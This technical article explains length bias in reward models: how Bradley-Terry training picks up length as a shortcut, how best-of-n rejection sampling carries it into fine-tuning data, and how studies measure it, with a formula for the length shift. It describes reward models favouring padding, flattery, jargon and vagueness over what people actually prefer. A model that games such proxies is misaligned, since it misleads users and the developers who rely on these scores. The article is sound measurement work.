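# Length bias in reward models and its transfer into rejection-sampled fine-tuning data

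## How reward scores are used to choose training data

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score estimating how much people would like the answer. One common use is choosing training data for language models. A language model generates more answers than its developers need, the reward model ranks them, and the developers train the next version on the top ones.

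Length bias means that an answer's length changes its reward score even when the quality of its content stays the same. The bias can favour long answers or short ones. Choosing training data with a biased score therefore gives longer or shorter examples than an unbiased score would, and a model trained on them tends to write answers of similar length.

The procedure goes by the name of rejection-sampled fine-tuning, and it has four steps:

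1. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, or writes one draft and then revises it.
2. A reward model scores every candidate.
3. A selection rule keeps the best candidates and throws away the rest.
4. Developers train a language model, often the same one, on what remains.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rejection sampling as very widely used and poorly documented. Successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ.

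### What fine-tuning copies

The last step is supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model to imitate example answers. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the objective in one line: over all pairs of a prompt x and an answer y in the dataset, maximise the sum of

log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), so this quantity is itself a sum, with one term for each token given everything before it. As Lambert explains, this is the same loss that developers use when they first train a model on raw text, except that they mask out the prompt and count only the answer's tokens.

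The marker that ends an answer is also a token, so the model learns where to stop in the same way that it learns which word comes next. If the training examples are long, its own answers will be too. The objective includes neither the reward scores nor the rejected candidates, so the model imitates the selected answer's facts, tone, layout and length alike, regardless of why that answer was selected.

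### How a reward model learns from pairs

The scores come from comparisons. People, or sometimes other models, see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden strength and sets the chance that one answer beats another at its share of their combined strength. If each strength is e to the power of a score r, that chance becomes σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair it minimises

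loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. When the two scores are equal the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and climbs to 2.13 if it trails by two.

Nothing in this formula refers to quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on score differences, and logistic regression will use anything that helps to predict the outcome. To see what that does with length, suppose the score is r = q + bL, where q stands for everything the network has picked up about content, L is the length of the answer and b is the weight on length. The slope of the loss with respect to b is then

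−(1 − p)(L⁺ − L⁻)

where p is the probability that the network currently gives to the recorded choice. A pair whose preferred answer is the longer one pushes b up, and a pair whose preferred answer is the shorter one pushes it down. The pairs that the network gets wrong push hardest. The weight settles at zero only if length has nothing left to predict once q has done its work.

In an extreme case where q is blank and the longer answer wins 60 out of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the shorter one. This gives length a bonus that nobody asked for, even though the people who made those 60 choices may have had good reasons for them.

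*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeller may prefer a longer answer because it appears more helpful. A preference label records which answer won but not the reason, so the training data cannot show whether the longer answer was more helpful or only appeared so. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on training with written critiques, argues that Bradley-Terry models tend to learn surface correlations because the labels omit this reason.

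*RRM* (2024) formally separates the contextual signal, meaning how well an answer meets the need behind the prompt, from artifacts such as length, bullet points and stock opening phrases. It shows that ordinary reward-model training cannot always distinguish artifacts that cause a preference from those that merely accompany it. For length, a dataset with many pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better would help to make this distinction.

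Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt does not change the loss, so training determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores 3.1 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2.4 on another.

### Rules for choosing

The most common rule is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The main alternative pools the answers to all prompts and keeps every answer that scores above a cut-off. Lambert illustrates both with invented scores for four answers to each of five prompts. The highest score for each prompt is in bold.

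| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.6** |

Best-of-n keeps one answer for each of the five prompts. A score cut-off of 0.7 also keeps five answers, but two are for prompt 3 and none are for prompt 5.

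The difference matters for length because a pooled cut-off selects prompts as well as answers. Best-of-n depends on the within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt. A pooled cut-off also depends on the pooled correlation, which is measured across answers to all prompts. If prompts that call for long answers happen to get high scores, the cut-off makes the answers in the dataset longer on average, even when length doesn't affect the ranking of answers to any single prompt.

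Reward scores still have some meaning across different prompts. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found in *LLAMA 2*, their paper on Meta's Llama 2 chat models, that their reward scores tracked human ratings of single answers well, although the reward models were trained only on pairs of answers.

Some pipelines combine a minimum score with picking the best answer. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer each query, and a grader scores the answers against a weighted checklist. The pipeline drops every answer that scores below a threshold, then keeps the best of the rest.

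Reward scores can also be used to choose between a draft and a self-revision, which the model writes after criticising the draft. The simplest rule scores both versions and keeps the one with the higher score. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for producing training data, has a variant that revises only answers that fail a test. The generator gets a note on the answer's weakest dimension and makes one targeted rewrite, which enters the dataset if it passes the same test. Unlike n samples from one model, a draft and its revision differ systematically, and the revision may well add text in response to the criticism.

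### Llama 2

Llama 2 is the standard historical example, partly because Meta published so much about it. Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss to push the scores of two answers further apart when the annotator's preference was stronger.

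Each round of training sampled K answers per prompt from the latest model, scored them with the best reward model available at the time, and kept the highest-scoring one as "the new gold standard" for fine-tuning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated these answers. The smaller models trained on its selected answers, so any effect of the selection on length also passed to them.

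At first, each round used only samples from the round before. The third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, so the team included top answers from all earlier rounds in later ones. The first four versions used rejection sampling alone. After that, the team added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that directly trains the model to get higher scores.

Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and median reward scores among N samples, for N from 1 to 100. The gap widens as N grows, and they interpreted it as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. This gain is measured in reward, so if part of the reward comes from length, part of the gap does too.

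A reward model's length preference would have the most influence when answers are close in quality, because the model is least accurate there. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports that its helpfulness model agreed with the human choice on 80.7% of pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of pairs marked "negligibly better" or unsure, barely better than chance. Answers that one model gives to the same prompt will often be close in quality. Picking the slightly worse one does little harm, but a small, consistent preference for longer text would decide many of these near-ties, always in favour of the longer answer.

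Repetition also matters because, from the second round on, the candidates can come from a model already fine-tuned on earlier selections. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, ran the same loop on a smaller open model and found this far more sample-efficient than drawing every round's candidates from the starting model.

### Current practice

The method is still in use, with added steps. For the chat data of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), developers took prompts from public collections of conversations, sampled several answers to each from another company's model, GLM-5, and used a reward model to select the best. This reward model is generative. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes this type of model, which writes a critique of the answer and then derives a score from it, whereas a Bradley-Terry model produces a score directly. A language model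 with a separate prompt plays the user to extend the conversation. Some earlier turns deliberately contain weaker answers, but the model trains only on the final turn.

Some training data is selected without a reward model. For GPU code, the same pipeline checks that each candidate compiles and gives correct results, then keeps the fastest. *GLM-4.5* (2025) uses correctness checks for questions with objective answers and reward models for subjective ones. Length bias in the reward model is therefore mostly a concern for open-ended requests, such as advice, explanation and creative writing, which have no independent check to catch it.

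Some pipelines filter directly by length. *GLM-4.5* removes "excessively short" samples, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) discards reasoning responses under 5,000 tokens on the grounds that shorter ones lack developed, multi-step reasoning. Such filters can make a dataset's average response longer regardless of its reward model, so a difference in average length between two published datasets is weak evidence of reward-model bias.

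### When a longer answer is better

A longer answer is often better. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue at noon and red at sunset. One answer explains only the noon half. A second is twice as long because it explains both, and it deserves a higher score. A third explains only noon, repeats the explanation in other words, and ends with a paragraph on how fascinating light is. If the third answer scores higher than the first, that is length bias. The second and third answers may have the same number of words, so word count alone doesn't distinguish useful length from padding, and neither does a positive correlation between length and score.

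Real datasets seldom include the comparison needed to tell whether length bias affected which answers were chosen. For *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept the highest-scored of several answers to each of 30,000 difficult prompts. The answers average 5,305 characters, much longer than in existing datasets, and the paper takes this as a sign of more detailed and knowledge-intensive material. That may be right, since hard questions need long answers. But a reward model chose the answers and GPT-4o provided the supporting quality ratings, and both models may have favored longer answers.

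Evidence is mixed on whether longer responses make better training data. *GLM-4.5* reports that removing the half of the prompts with the shortest responses improved mathematics and science results by 2 to 4%, with half the data. Length probably served there as a rough marker of difficulty, because the rule chose among prompts and not among answers to one prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that after a switch to a teacher model with more concise reasoning, the trained model kept improving over several passes through the data, whereas the earlier teacher's data had largely stopped helping after one. The paper suggests that a smaller model may take longer to learn from denser text.

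Measuring length takes some care. Touvron and colleagues count tokens, and the responses in their preference data average 234. Yin and colleagues count characters and put their average at around 1,300 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. Other researchers count words. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. Llama 2's splits every number into single digits, so 2026 takes four tokens. For models that reason in writing before they answer, the length also depends on whether the count includes the reasoning. Ratios of lengths are easier to compare across units than absolute differences.

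Three questions apply to any dataset that a reward model helped choose. The first is whether the score depends on length when content quality stays the same. If it does, the second is how much of that preference passes through selection into the training data, and from there into the trained model's answers. The third is, when judges prefer the new model's answers to the old model's, how much of the measured gain comes from length.

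## Evidence that reward models respond to length

The first evidence came in 2023, when two research groups found that reward models' scores correlated positively with answer length. Later researchers ran a better test by changing an answer's length and scoring it again. Length affected the scores of most models they tested, but often by less than the early correlations suggested, and some strong recent reward models tend to score shorter answers higher.

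### Correlations in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public comparison datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, with winners chosen by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs from technical question-and-answer sites, where the winner is the answer with more upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies from a language model. Its creators steered one reply in each pair with a prompt, such as a request to be unhelpful, and labeled that reply the loser without judging the text.

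For each dataset, the researchers calculated how often always picking the longer answer would match the labels. They also had a language model write eight answers to each prompt, scored them, and computed the Pearson correlation between length and score within each prompt. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The last row of the table gives the average of these correlations.

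| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People | Upvotes | Prompts |
| Labels matched by always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Labels matched by the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The labels lean only slightly towards longer answers. A reward model that used only which answer was longer would best fit the labels by scoring the longer one 0.23 points higher on WebGPT, 0.39 on Stack and 0.54 on RLCD. By the same calculation, a 60% win rate gives 0.41. Yet the reward models' scores follow length closely, and most closely on WebGPT, where length predicts the labels worst.

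Part of the explanation is that a correlation depends on what else is varying. Take again the score r = q + bL, with a content part q and a weight b on length. If q and L are unrelated, then

correlation = b·s(L) / √( s(q)² + b²·s(L)² )

where s(L) and s(q) are the standard deviations of length and of the content part among the answers. Suppose that ordinary variation in length moves the score by 0.3 points. If content varies by 0.3 points too, the correlation is 0.71. If content varies by a full point, the correlation falls to 0.29, with the same weight on length. Eight answers from one small model to one prompt are probably close in quality, so a modest bonus for length can account for much of the difference between their scores. Best-of-n selection works on just this kind of candidate set, which is why the within-prompt figures deserve attention even though they don't measure the size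 of the bonus.

The models had also learned little besides length. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with the labels only about six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

To look for the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked how the model scored each training pair during training. After each pass through the data, they recorded the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. They averaged these differences, leaving out the first pass because it was noisy, and called the result the model's confidence. It is positive when the model's ranking of the pair matches the label and negative when the ranking is reversed.

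Confidence was close to zero for most pairs, so the models barely distinguished the two answers. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that the share in which the preferred answer was longer rose steadily with confidence. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when a model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong, so in both cases the model had usually given the longer answer the higher score. The pattern was clearest for WebGPT.

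Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may disproportionately affect what the model learns. This is consistent with how the loss works, since the model keeps giving weight to length wherever length helps predict preferences that content doesn't explain. But the labels' bias towards longer answers can't be the whole cause, because on RLCD the correlation between length and reward was still 0.62 after they balanced the pairs by length.

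The confidently wrong pairs make a length shortcut likely, but they don't rule out another explanation. If longer answers are usually better and some labels are mistakes, a reward model that judged content perfectly would produce the same pattern. It would disagree with the mistaken labels, and most of its confident disagreements would be on pairs where the longer answer was better but had been labeled worse.

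Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar relation with other data. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, used it to score 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned language model, and plotted each score against the logarithm of the output's length. Scores rose with length. They treat length as a confounder, a nuisance feature that accompanies good content and also influences the learned score, for instance because annotators lean towards longer text. They argue that the correlation contradicts what people want, since length alone should not determine how helpful an answer is. That premise is reasonable, but a scatter plot can't establish that length alone raised the scores.

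### What a correlation leaves open

Longer answers often contain more useful content, so even a reward model with no length bias can give scores that correlate with length. A correlation of 0.72 could come from useful content, padding, or any mixture of the two.

Mixing prompts adds another problem. The covariance of length and score over a whole dataset, which is what a pooled correlation rescales, splits exactly into two parts:

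cov(L, r) = average of cov(L, r) within each prompt + cov(mean L per prompt, mean r per prompt)

Only the within-prompt part of the relationship between length and reward affects selection among answers to the same prompt. The between-prompt part reflects which prompts get long answers and which get high scores, and the training loss does not determine it.

The within-prompt and between-prompt correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose one prompt has answers of 10 and 20 words that score 0 and −0.5, and another has answers of 200 and 210 words that score 3 and 2.5. The shorter answer scores higher for both prompts, so the within-prompt correlation is −1, but the pooled correlation over all four answers is 0.98. The plot by Shen and colleagues pools all 4,000 outputs, so some of its slope may come from differences between prompts. The within-prompt figures of Singhal and colleagues avoid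 this problem, but they still don't separate the effect of length from that of content.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe an experiment in which a correlation gives a clearly wrong answer. They took a small classifier that estimates whether a film review is positive and treated its output as a reward. A review's length should hardly affect this output. The researchers then sampled reviews in different proportions. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The average score of long reviews minus the average score of short ones grew steadily from sample to sample, even though the classifier stayed the same and only the mix of reviews changed.

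### Changing the length and keeping the content

Measuring length bias directly requires pairs of answers that differ only in length. Nobody has a supply of such pairs, so researchers ask a language model to make them. Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else.

The rewriting model does not quite obey. It also fixes typos, tidies the layout and smooths the prose, and a reward model may respond to all of that. To deal with this, the researchers rewrite twice. For an answer that starts out short, the method goes like this:

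1. Ask the language model for a longer version.
2. Ask it to make that longer version short again.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
4. Average the differences over many answers.

For an answer that starts out long, step 2 comes before step 1. Both texts being compared have been through the rewriting model, so both have had their typos fixed. The comparison does not use the original's score.

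Reber and colleagues tested the idea on an attribute that should not affect a reward model's score, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made it start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is surely the correct estimate.

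The same thing happens with length. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, with the scores that a reward model called ArmoRM gave to the original and to both rewrites. One answer, an untidy list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. The longer version scored 0.174, and the version cut back down scored 0.163. Comparing only the original and the longer version would suggest that length added 0.040, but most of that gain came from tidying the text, and the two rewrites differ by only 0.010. Between the original and the first rewrite, the longer text scores higher in all eight examples, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer text scores higher in five of the eight, and its average lead is 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to support conclusions about ArmoRM, but they do show how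 much the apparent effect of length depends on which versions are compared.

The reasoning behind the second rewrite takes one line of algebra. Write the score as A + B, where A depends on length and on whatever the rewriting leaves alone, and B depends on the side effects of rewriting. The difference between the rewrites is then

A(long) − A(short) + B(side effects in the long rewrite) − B(side effects in the short rewrite)

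If the side effects are the same on average in both directions, the two B terms cancel over many answers and only the effect of length remains. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under this assumption and a second one, that the side effects add to the score without interacting with length.

The first assumption is harder to accept for length than for an opening vowel, because a model that lengthens an answer must add something, perhaps an example or a useful clarification, while a model that shortens one must decide what to drop. One of the eight answers, a recollection of the early days of Reddit, scored 0.137 at its original length, 0.113 after GPT-4o shortened it, and 0.110 after GPT-4o lengthened it again. The first rewrite probably lost details that the second couldn't restore. If so, the two rewrites contain about the same information at different lengths, as a test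 of length bias requires. In other cases the longer rewrite may well be more informative, in which case it partly deserves a higher score. There is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so the researchers checked by reading samples, and they say that judging quality remains subjective.

They applied the method to several reward models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in 2024. Simply comparing long answers with short ones gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. They concluded that length bias in reward models may be mostly an artifact of the simple comparison. One of the models was a version of another that its developers had retrained to remove several biases, including length bias. The double rewrite showed that the retraining had reduced length bias less than it seemed to, and may have introduced a penalty on complex answers.

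This is a serious challenge to the early work, but it has two gaps. The average effect can be near zero even if a model scores longer responses higher on some prompts and shorter ones higher on others. The method also treats zero as the ideal effect, although people may prefer one of the two versions.

### The same pairs in front of people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double rewrite and added human judges. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question, lengthened its answer, and then shortened the longer version. The two rewrites form the test pair.

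Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. All were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 comparisons. On average, they gave the longer answer the higher score 60.1% of the time.

Three people also judged each pair and could call a tie, with the majority vote deciding the result. After the researchers dropped ties and fully split votes, 89 pairs remained. The majority preferred the longer answer in 30 of them (33.7%).

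People mostly preferred the shorter version, while the reward models mostly scored the longer one higher. The main finding is this 26-point gap. The models' 60.1% rate of favoring the longer version means little alone, because with 89 pairs it is not far from what chance could produce, and a preference for longer answers is not a fault if people share it. For example, the models scored the version formatted as a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so the models were close to human preferences on that feature.

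The human judgments in this comparison are noisier than the headline result suggests. The paper reports an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, the lowest of the five features it studied. It counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so this rate corresponds to 14 unanimous pairs and 75 split ones. Only 16% of the votes were therefore unanimous, compared with the 25% expected from three people tossing coins, although the comparison is rough because annotators could also choose a tie. The human verdict on any single pair is thus unreliable. The overall preference is more reliable, because coin tosses would have split the majorities roughly evenly, and the actual split of 30 to 59 is well outside that range.

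In the paper, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but this figure is an average over five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Jargon and vagueness had conflict rates above 50%. The correlations, +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, are also averages over the five features, so neither result measures the effect of length alone.

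These results conflict less with those of Reber and colleagues than they seem to, because one study measures the average difference in score and the other counts wins. If the differences follow a bell curve, a 60% win rate requires an average lead of only a quarter of their standard deviation. A reward model can therefore have a small average length effect and still pick the longer text three times out of five. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of text. Bharadwaj and colleagues add a human baseline. People tend to prefer the shorter version when the longer one says nothing new, so even a reward model that was neutral about length would choose padded text more often than people do.

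Their questions were all short, in English, and without follow-up turns. People plausibly tolerate less padding in answers to such questions than in answers to harder ones. They also had three commercial chatbots of the time judge which answer was better. The chatbots' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

### Recent models that penalise long answers

The 2025 test had preferences but no correct answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a public set of school math word problems, where a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. They built three solutions to each problem.

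Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, tried each problem 100 times. The researchers checked the results and sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. Then they asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, with more explanation and the same final answer. The average lengths were:

- concise and correct, 171.1 words
- verbose and correct, 477.3 words
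- incorrect, 183.9 words

The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, once with the concise correct solution and once with the verbose one. If length has no influence, the two success rates should match. The researchers require only that verbosity not make a wrong answer beat a right one; length may otherwise affect scores.

They tested five reward models. The oldest, which they call DeBERTa after the network it builds on, is a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project. Of the four recent models, three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which shares a training recipe across different base models, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest Llama-based Skywork model led RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, when the paper came out.

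| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward longer answers, with little else affecting its choices. When the right and wrong solutions are about equally long, it does no better than chance. When the right solution is nearly three times as long as the wrong one, it picks the right one 84% of the time. This higher accuracy comes from the difference in length rather than any improvement at mathematics, but DeBERTa would score as well as the best of the newer models on a benchmark whose correct answers happened to be long.

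The four newer models have the opposite bias. All four distinguish correct from incorrect solutions fairly well when the lengths are similar, but do worse when the correct solution is long. The Allen Institute's model loses 25 points of accuracy, which leaves it only a little above chance. Fein and colleagues find a statistically significant bias in all five models. They attribute the reversal to developers overcorrecting when they curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for verbose answers.

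Length bias may not explain the full size of the gaps. The verbose solutions were rewritten only once, without the second rewrite that cancels side effects, and the small model that wrote them may have introduced errors that a reward model should penalize. But three of the four newer models recovered most of the lost accuracy after the researchers removed a length-related direction from their internal activations, which should not happen if mathematical errors caused most of the loss. The exception was Skywork-Llama-8B, which had lost the least accuracy to begin with.

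The test also doesn't show that these models prefer short answers everywhere. A solution padded to 477 words is unusual, and people might dislike it too. In an ordinary selection step, the candidates vary in length without any request for padding. To test this case as well, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an even smaller model, write 64 answers to each prompt, and computed within-prompt correlations on GSM8K and on AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. They also computed pooled correlations over the answers in RewardBench 2. The pooled figures are Spearman rank correlations, so they can be compared with the others in sign but only roughly in size.

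| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |

The pooled correlation between score and length is positive for every model, including the four that penalise verbose solutions. The Allen Institute's model penalises them most, yet its pooled correlation is +0.369. Anyone who plotted its scores against length, as researchers did in 2023, would conclude that it favours long answers.

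The within-prompt correlations, even DeBERTa's, are much smaller than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported. The figures are not strictly comparable because the prompts, answering models and reward models all differ. Still, correlations of 0.1 or less would be surprising if a current reward model behaved like those of 2023.

The direction of the length preference also changes with the task. The three Skywork models slightly favour longer answers on general instructions and show almost no length preference on sampled mathematics solutions, but all three give a correct solution a lower score after it is padded. The same learned behaviour could produce both the preference for longer answers and the penalty for padding. Longer natural answers to an open-ended request may cover more material, so a preference for them need not be a bias. Padding a finished proof or calculation adds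 little, and a reward model that has learned to penalise padding will lower its score.

The difference between the 2025 and 2026 findings can't be attributed simply to newer models. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models trained on an earlier Skywork collection tended to score longer text higher, but they tested the models on everyday questions, not mathematics. Nobody has run both sets of models through both tests, so it is still unclear how much of the reversal comes from the training data and how much from the task.

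*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model's reliance on a feature as the feature's weight in the best linear approximation of the score. When length L is the only feature, and L and the score r are both measured relative to their averages, this weight is cov(L, r)/var(L). Both terms are averages over a collection of answers, so the same model can have a different weight, even one of the opposite sign, on answers from another source.

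They give an example with the same five models, using a published correction that fits a curve of score against length over all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four newer models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction. The two 2026 papers share their lead authors and much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmations. But the split of the covariance into two parts is algebra and doesn't depend on the data.

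Reward models vary so much in how they respond to length that general statements about them are a poor guide to a dataset that one of them has already helped to choose. DeBERTa and the Allen Institute's model differ by almost 60 points in how they respond to the same inflated solutions, and a label such as "state of the art" is no guide to where another model would fall. The useful measurement is the within-prompt correlation between length and reward, including its sign. It should be computed with the reward model that did the choosing, on prompts like those in the dataset, using several answers per prompt from the language model that wrote the candidates. Rewrites at different lengths, ideally with human choices on the same pairs, are then needed to find out how much of that correlation is bias and how much is a fair reward for saying more.

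## How keeping the top-scored answer changes length

Best-of-n selection changes a dataset's average length by an amount that depends on the within-prompt correlation between score and length, the spread of the candidates' lengths, and the number of candidates. A short formula combines these into an estimate in tokens.

### The formula

Consider many answers from one model to one prompt. Their lengths average μ tokens, with standard deviation σ. Let z be an answer's score, measured in standard deviations above the average for that prompt. If average length rises or falls in a straight line with score, then

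L = μ + ρσz + e

where ρ is the within-prompt correlation and e is the part of the length that the score does not predict. Best-of-n keeps the candidate with the highest z. The choice does not depend on e, so e still averages zero among the kept answers. On average, then, the kept answer is longer than a typical candidate by

ρ · σ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

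| Candidates, n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(n) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.04 | 2.34 |

For other values of n up to 100 million, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution is about (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*).

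Statisticians call the length of the top-scored answer a concomitant of an order statistic, which is the value of one quantity for an item picked by its rank on another. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses the result to speed up database searches and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. Pham's version assumes that the two quantities are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve. For the average length, it is enough that the candidates are independent draws from one model, the straight-line relation holds, and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, even if the lengths are not.

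The assumption most likely to fail is that score rises linearly with length. A reward model may favor longer answers only up to some length, in which case the formula overstates the shift in length for large n. Near-duplicate candidates also break the independence assumption, so eight samples that include three copies of one answer behave more like six independent samples.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so their spread does not appear in the formula. The gain in reward, however, does depend on that spread. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, reports that best-of-5 selection helped less on datasets where the candidates for one item had similar scores. If eight answers are almost tied, keeping the top-scored one gains little reward, but that answer can still be longer by the full ρσm(n).

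### A worked example

Singhal and colleagues report enough data to try the formula on real models. In addition to the correlations in the previous section, they give results for sampling eight answers to each prompt and keeping the longest. This is the same as selecting with a score that correlates perfectly with length, so the kept answers should exceed the average length by σ · m(8). Multiplying that excess by ρ estimates how much longer than average a reward model's chosen answers would be, even if σ is unknown.

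| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of one answer, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length of the longest of 8 | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Excess of the longest | 41 | 46 | 58 |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| **Estimated excess of the top-scored of 8** | **30** | **25** | **39** |
| Estimated increase over the average | 30% | 12% | 66% |

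The last two rows are estimates, and the RLCD figure is probably too high. Dividing 58 by 1.42 gives a standard deviation of about 41 tokens, while the average length is only 59. A normal distribution with those values would give 7% of the answers a negative length, so the real lengths must be skewed, with a few answers much longer than the rest. In a distribution skewed this way, the longest of eight answers is more than 1.42 standard deviations above the average. For an exponential distribution it is 1.72 above, which lowers the RLCD estimate to 32 tokens. The Stack estimate may instead be too low, because answers there were already close to the length limit and the longest of eight could not be much longer than the others.

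The calculation also multiplies the average ρ by the average σ. Both vary from prompt to prompt, so an exact calculation would average their product instead. If the reward model responds most to length on prompts where lengths vary most, the true shift is larger than the table shows.

The same arithmetic gives much smaller length shifts for current reward models. The four recent models that Fein and colleagues tested had within-prompt correlations between −0.06 and 0.13 on general instructions. With a correlation of 0.1 and the length spreads above, the kept answers would be 4 to 6 tokens longer than average. At −0.06, they would be 2 to 4 tokens shorter. A modest effect like this would be compatible with the best-of-five dataset of Yin and colleagues, whose kept answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

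### More candidates and more variety

Increasing n is an inefficient way to change length. Going from 8 candidates to 64 requires eight times as much sampling but raises m(n) by only about two thirds. Pham notes that m(n) approaches √(2 ln n) for very large n.

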